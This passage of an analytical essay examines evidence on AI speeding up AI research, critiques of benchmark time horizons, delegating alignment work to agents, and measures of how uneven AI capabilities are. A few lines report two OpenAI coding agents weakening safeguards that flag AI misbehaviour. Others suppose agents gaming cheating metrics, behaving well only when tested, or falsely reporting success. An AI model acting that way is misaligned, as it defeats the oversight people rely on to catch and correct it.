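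Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The assessment also wasn't a controlled experiment, because there was no equivalent company working without AI to compare Anthropic with.

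The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It therefore measures progress on well-defined tasks, and progress on judgement could be slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the conclusion also depends on which models are included. Progress in public models alone could look steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. Including unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration.

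Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. In terms of growth rates,

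g = g_compute + g_methods

If computing power and methods each contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two are equally important, so that

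rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Cotra estimates that, with the same computing power, discovering methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12-fold. This seems to support the calculation, but it isn't strong evidence because both numbers are very uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged how AI affected their speed.

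Anthropic has another measure, which doesn't depend on people's sense of how much faster they work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by the time they would take a person, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. People still led about three-quarters of the work, which shows that AI can speed up research without fully automating it.

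### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks make agents look far more capable than they are at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with ones he calculated from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their agents performed internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

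Naam estimates that the most capable models on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

His explanation is that benchmarks leave out the mess of real work because they need tasks that a program can score as a success or failure. METR has made similar points about its own tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. Naam mainly disagrees with forecasters who extend the benchmark trend until agents can do years of human work.

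OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each time range on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting METR's formula through the two points gives these horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 51 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

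The 80% horizons are very approximate because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, the October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's numbers imply, and only slightly higher than the March figure. He appears to be right that reliable unaided work at OpenAI was still limited to quite short tasks.

The 50% horizon, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. This horizon and METR's 27 hours differ by a factor of about 12, much less than any of Naam's ratios. If the method is accurate and the mix of tasks stayed similar, agents at OpenAI were quickly getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

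### Replies to Naam

Naam's article addresses several objections, including that the ECI may not be the best measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Accounting for some of them reduces the gap a lot.

He estimated most of his benchmark time horizons from models' ECI scores instead of measuring them. For the leading models this gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's longest measured horizon was 27 hours at 50%. METR's 80% horizons have usually been a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, which suggests an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 33-fold ratio, which compares matching models, is therefore more believable than the 133-fold one.

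A ratio of two horizons can also exaggerate a difference in ability. An internal horizon of 12 minutes falls between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. A slight change in difficulty there could change the horizon several-fold. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a horizon 33 times shorter could reflect a much smaller difference in ability.

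METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR bases it on how long people new to the project take, and on a few real problems its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take. If those estimates reflect an experienced OpenAI researcher's speed, a two-hour task at OpenAI might be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. That could explain the entire 12-fold gap at 50% success, but the contractor comparison covers too few problems to show that it explains most of it.

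Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over. They have less reason to give an agent a tidy, benchmark-like job if they have already automated it, and the September report found that they were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. An agent could get better at everything while its success rate stayed the same because people gave it harder tasks.

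Impossible tasks may have the largest effect on the 80% horizon. A researcher might ask an agent to use a file it can't open, or to fix a slowdown that turns out to have no fix. If a share u of tasks is impossible, whatever their length, the chance of success becomes

(1 − u) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where the rest of the formula is METR's. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, impossible tasks shorten the measured horizons by these factors:

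| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |

If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. If 19% were impossible, this alone would produce a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons about as large as Naam's 33-fold ratio, even though the 50% horizon would fall by less than half. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew.

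This doesn't show that 19% of the tasks are impossible. The useful test would be to measure how often agents fail at tasks that take a person five minutes. If they failed often, the short 80% horizon would have little to do with task length. Even then, agents would still fall short, because a good colleague quickly says when a request is impossible, whereas an agent may spend hours on it or falsely report success.

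Naam has good reason to say that a benchmark horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean an employer can hand over 27-hour jobs. His ratios are much weaker evidence of how fast agents are improving or how much they speed up research. An agent that needs help on most long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time.

### Handing over alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend and finding out when they don't. OpenAI gives it as one reason for automating AI research, since an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. But the evidence from ordinary AI research suggests that agents are ready for only some parts of this work.

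| Part of alignment research | How someone can check the result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | Compare alerts with known problems | 79% unaided success at OpenAI |
| Writing code for a planned experiment | Run tests and repeat the experiment | Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks |
| Designing a new evaluation | Ask experts whether it measures the right thing | METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful |
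| Judging an argument that a model is safe | Compare the reasoning of several experts | Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |

Even OpenAI's 79% in the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers problems with training runs in general. A crashed run is much easier to notice than a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and there may be no list of known cases of that behavior to compare the alerts with.

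Agents could do a lot of useful alignment work under these limits. A researcher with an idea for a new monitoring method could have agents build it, try it on a dozen models and look for cases where it fails. The researcher would still have to decide whether the cases were realistic and whether a good result was a reason to trust a more capable model. Mythos 5's poor choice of success measures would be particularly harmful in alignment work. An agent told to reduce cheating might measure success by the rate of cheating on a known test, then lower that rate by training the model to recognise the test.

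Checking is also harder when the agent itself may be misbehaving. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. Reviewers of alignment work therefore have to look for shortcuts and missing safeguards as well as honest mistakes. This makes checking slower, and delegation saves no time if checking the work properly takes as long as doing it, which may be the case for a safety argument.

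The same skills also speed up capability research, the work of making models more powerful. OpenAI lists the steps in improving a model as designing the improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and adding what works to the main training run. Alignment researchers need most of these steps too. An agent that can find a fault in a training run can do so whether the run is meant to make a model safer or better at chemistry.

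Companies decide what their agents work on. OpenAI estimates that contributions to its safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were mostly staffing decisions, and a company under commercial pressure could make different ones.

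Restricting one kind of work doesn't necessarily free up resources for safety. In August, OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra models because it had early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed. Some of the experiments on those other models may have been about safety.

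Even if a company divided its agents equally, capability research might speed up more, because programs can score more of its results. Suppose agents speed up checkable work tenfold but don't speed up judgement. A project that is 80% checkable work and 20% judgement would then take 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. A project that is half judgement would take 0.55 of its original time, making it only about 1.8 times as fast.

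These shares are invented, and alignment projects vary. Some, such as reducing how often agents break a clear rule, may be as easy to check as anything in capability research. But if alignment work as a whole depends more on judgement than capability research does, it will tend to fall behind as agents improve, unless companies give it more of the people who are good at deciding what to test and whether to believe the results.

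## Whether the profile became smoother between 2024 and 2026

Reasoning models improved at almost every kind of task between 2024 and 2026, so their profile became smoother only if they improved faster where they were weak. The same results can support opposite answers, depending on how improvement is measured. For example, if a model's score rises from 10% to 50% at reading clocks and from 90% to 99% at algebra, it gains far more points on clocks but eliminates only 44% of its errors there, compared with 90% in algebra.

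### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the jaggedness index in January 2026. It first puts each of a model's scores on a human scale:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score and σ_i is the standard deviation of human scores. A z_i of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. Scores beyond a limit C are then clipped, so with a limit of 3, a z_i of 8 counts as 3 and a z_i of −5 counts as −3. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores, z′_i, across N tasks:

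J = √( Σ (z′_i − z̄′)² / N )

where z̄′ is their average. A perfectly smooth profile has an index of zero, and the index can't exceed C.

For example, Morris and colleagues compared two Google models on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1, an early set of grid puzzles from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

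| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME score, out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME on the human scale | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 on the human scale | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two human-scaled scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. The newer model is better at both tasks and its index is 0.6 lower, so by this measure Gemini became smoother.

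Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and leave measuring real profiles to later research. It would be weak evidence anyway, mainly because the AIME has only 15 questions. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 on the human scale, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Any model with full marks on both tests has an index of 0.47, no matter how far its mathematical ability exceeds what the contest tests.

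The apparent smoothing disappears when progress is measured by the percentage reduction in errors instead of points gained. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.75 points on the AIME, compared with 1.80 for its predecessor, a reduction of 58%. On the puzzles, the error rate fell from 59% to 25%, also a reduction of 58%.

The limit of 3 made no difference here, because even full marks fall below it. On harder tests it could reverse the result, as these invented scores show:

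| | Mathematics | Vision | Index without a limit | Index with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | −1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Newer model | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The newer model has a wider gap between its mathematics and its weaker vision, but its clipped index is half the older model's. Once a model is more than three standard deviations above people on every task, its index is zero, however much its scores differ beyond that limit. Morris and colleagues have a good reason for the limit, since a single vastly superhuman skill could otherwise dominate the index. They also suggest a measure of spread based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme scores.

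The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the index had included a third task on which both models were two standard deviations below people, it would have risen slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76, because the newer model improved elsewhere but not on that task. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows a real weakness of this kind in storing long-term memories.

The two human averages also come from different groups of people. AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics, and ordinary adults would score much lower, probably low enough to put both Gemini models above the limit. The index would then not reflect any further progress in mathematics. Finally, the ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training data came to include many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of puzzle.

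### Ratio, lag and gap

Time horizons avoid some of these problems, because a task can always be longer. But two horizons can be compared in at least three ways. Take an invented example in which a model has a horizon of 60 minutes for programming and 3 minutes for using a computer through its screen, and both horizons double every four months:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
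| Programming | 60 minutes | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Computer use | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Ratio | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lag | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Gap | 57 minutes | 7 hours 36 minutes | 60 hours 48 minutes |

The lag is the time computer use needs to reach the level programming has now. If both horizons double every T months and the ratio between them is R, then

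lag = T × log₂ R

which gives 4 × 4.32 = 17.3 months. By the ratio and the lag, nothing has changed. The gap in minutes, however, grows eightfold every year.

A widening gap in minutes is poor evidence that a profile is becoming more jagged, because the gap can keep growing for years even when the weaker ability is catching up. Suppose computer use doubled every three months instead of every four. After a year the ratio would have fallen from 20 to 10, but the gap would have grown from 57 minutes to more than seven hours. The gap would peak almost four years from the start, and computer use would overtake programming five months later.

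The lag can also mislead, because it shrinks whenever progress speeds up. METR estimated early on that horizons doubled every seven months, and in November 2026 it estimated that they doubled every 3.6 months. If computer use had sped up by the same factor, a constant ratio of 20 would have meant a lag of 30 months at the old rate and 16 months at the new one. Someone waiting for a particular weakness to disappear would have noticed a big improvement, although the shape of the profile hadn't changed. This may partly explain why people who follow AI closely feel that its weaknesses are vanishing.

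The evidence on ratios is thin. METR's comparison of different kinds of work found that computer use was improving about as fast as the stronger subjects, but it dates from July 2025 and relied on rough estimates of task length. Repeating it with the models of late 2026 would be informative, but the testers would need enough long tasks, just as the jaggedness index needs a hard enough mathematics test. If the programming horizon in the example had reached 64 hours but the tasks were only long enough to measure 16, the ratio would appear to have fallen from 20 to 5.

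### One number for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks don't record how long their tasks take people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them anyway, by assuming that each model has a single general ability. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

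1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability, which is its ECI score, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with ability. These two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
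| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The first figure comes from 13 models between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, and the second from 10 models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, close to the trend for reasoning models in September 2026.

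When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the time horizon doubles about every four months at 14 points a year and every ten months at 6 points a year.

The comparison is between two periods as well as two kinds of model, and other things changed at about the same time, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing time spent on each answer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the units because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do on an IQ test. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster. The acceleration is probably real, though, since METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, and they use a completely different unit.

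### Faster progress and smoother progress

General ability can rise faster without the profile becoming smoother. If every skill improved twice as fast, the index would rise twice as fast and the profile would keep its shape. The index would also rise faster if only mathematics and programming improved faster, as long as enough of the benchmarks tested them.

There is some evidence that AI progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of growth curve on four measures of progress, judging each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months. It found that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined index of mathematics tests. For these three, the best description was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before.

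The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems, and a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A program can score the results, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that developers hadn't focused their recent training on work under such tight restrictions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

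Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If it didn't, the profile became more jagged after September 2024, even though models improved almost everywhere. The report's data are not enough to settle this, because they include no long-running measure of judgement to compare with the others.

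A more basic limitation for this purpose is that the index compares models only with one another. Suppose people score 90% on two benchmarks, but one has a difficulty of 130 for AI and the other 170, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 would score 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. That profile is very jagged by human standards, yet the model's ECI alone predicts both scores perfectly.

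At an ECI of 190, the same formula gives 99.8% and 88%. The difference in scores has shrunk from 76 points to 12, but the benchmarks are still 40 ECI points apart, which is almost three years of progress at 14 points a year. Whether the profile has become smoother therefore depends on whether we measure it by scores or by the extra progress a model needs to reach the same score on the harder benchmark.

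### What is left after general ability

If a single ability explained all the differences between models' benchmark scores, removing its effect would leave only noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, looked for patterns in what remained. The analysis used principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and the next captures as much as possible of what is left.

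The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights in it, so it looks like general ability. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (computer use) | 0.37 |
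| OSWorld (computer use) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | −0.26 |
| VPCT (visual physics) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than you would expect from its general ability. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

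This modestly supports the view that developers' priorities shape a model's profile, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The author contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

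Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, so they would be strongly correlated in a sample of children aged 3 to 15, even though neither causes the other. Newer models may similarly be better at both law and chemistry because their developers worked on both. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this problem but leave much less data.

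The large first component may also be partly due to how the analysis handled missing scores. Most models have results on only some benchmarks, and the author filled the gaps using the five most similar models. This probably makes the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the kind of task made only a modest difference.

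### Mathematics and software

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores predicted. They did worse than predicted on mathematics, but the shortfall was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the weakness that helped define "Claudiness" was nearly gone by the spring of 2026.

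Other differences remained. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164 against Astra's 166, but scored 167 for software. The six-point difference between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, but it is also about as wide as the 90% intervals for leading models' general scores, so it is weak evidence of an uneven profile.

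These indices can't show long-term differences in the pace of improvement between subjects, such as whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software since 2024. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet always at 130 and GPT-5 always at 150. If GPT-5 had improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by twice as much in mathematics as in software, both indices would still show a rise of 20 points. The indices can show a sudden jump or a change in one company's relative strengths.

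Tests that have become too easy are a growing problem for the general index too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a new statistical method that can't handle a score of 100%, so it counts such a score as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the choice of 99.9% affects the results.

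On the ARC-AGI curve above, a score of 99% corresponds to an ECI of about 167, and 99.9% to about 178. A gain of less than one percentage point on the test therefore adds 11 points of ECI, equivalent to more than nine months of progress. The actual effect on a model's ECI is smaller because the index combines several benchmarks, but it will grow as more of them reach their ceilings.

A high general score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

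### Choosing a measure and collecting the data

Each measure is useful for a different question:

| Question | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How different is a model's profile from a typical person's? | Jaggedness index | Easy tests and clipping hide further progress |
| Are weak abilities catching up with strong ones? | Ratio of time horizons | Too few long tasks |
| How soon will a weak ability reach today's strong level? | Lag | Progress may speed up or slow down |
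| How much longer are the tasks people can delegate in one area than in another? | Gap in hours | It usually grows even when the ratio is falling |
| Is overall progress speeding up? | Epoch's general index | It can rise without the profile becoming smoother |
| Do companies' models have different strengths? | Separate indices and leftover components | They compare models with each other, not with people |

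An employer may find a simple threshold more useful than any of these. If a job requires 30 minutes of reliable computer use, the employer needs to know when models' time horizon for computer use passes 30 minutes, not how far ahead programming is at the time.

To find out whether the whole profile became smoother, researchers would need to test every generation of models on the same tasks. These should come from a list compiled without AI's strengths or weaknesses in mind. Morris and colleagues mention O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations that includes 232 work activities. An index based on a random sample of 50 tasks would have a standard error of roughly 10%, and 200 tasks would reduce that to 5%. Reusing the same tasks would also make changes between models easier to detect.

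Testers would also need to know how much people's scores vary on each task, as well as the average. Humanity's First Exam had four people try each candidate puzzle, enough to catch a confusing question but far too few to estimate a standard deviation. The tasks would have to be hard enough that several more generations of models could still improve on them. Testers would also have to record each model's scaffold and computing budget, since memory settings alone changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 by dozens of points.

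OpenAI has deprecated o1 and o3, so outside researchers may be unable to run new tests on these early reasoning models and may have to rely on old results. DeepSeek's R1 is a partial substitute, because anyone can download it and test it.

Half of the tasks should stay secret. If the profile became smoother on the public tasks but not on the secret ones, the most likely explanation would be that developers had trained models on the weaknesses they could see. If it became equally smooth on both, models would be getting better at things nobody had specifically trained them to do.
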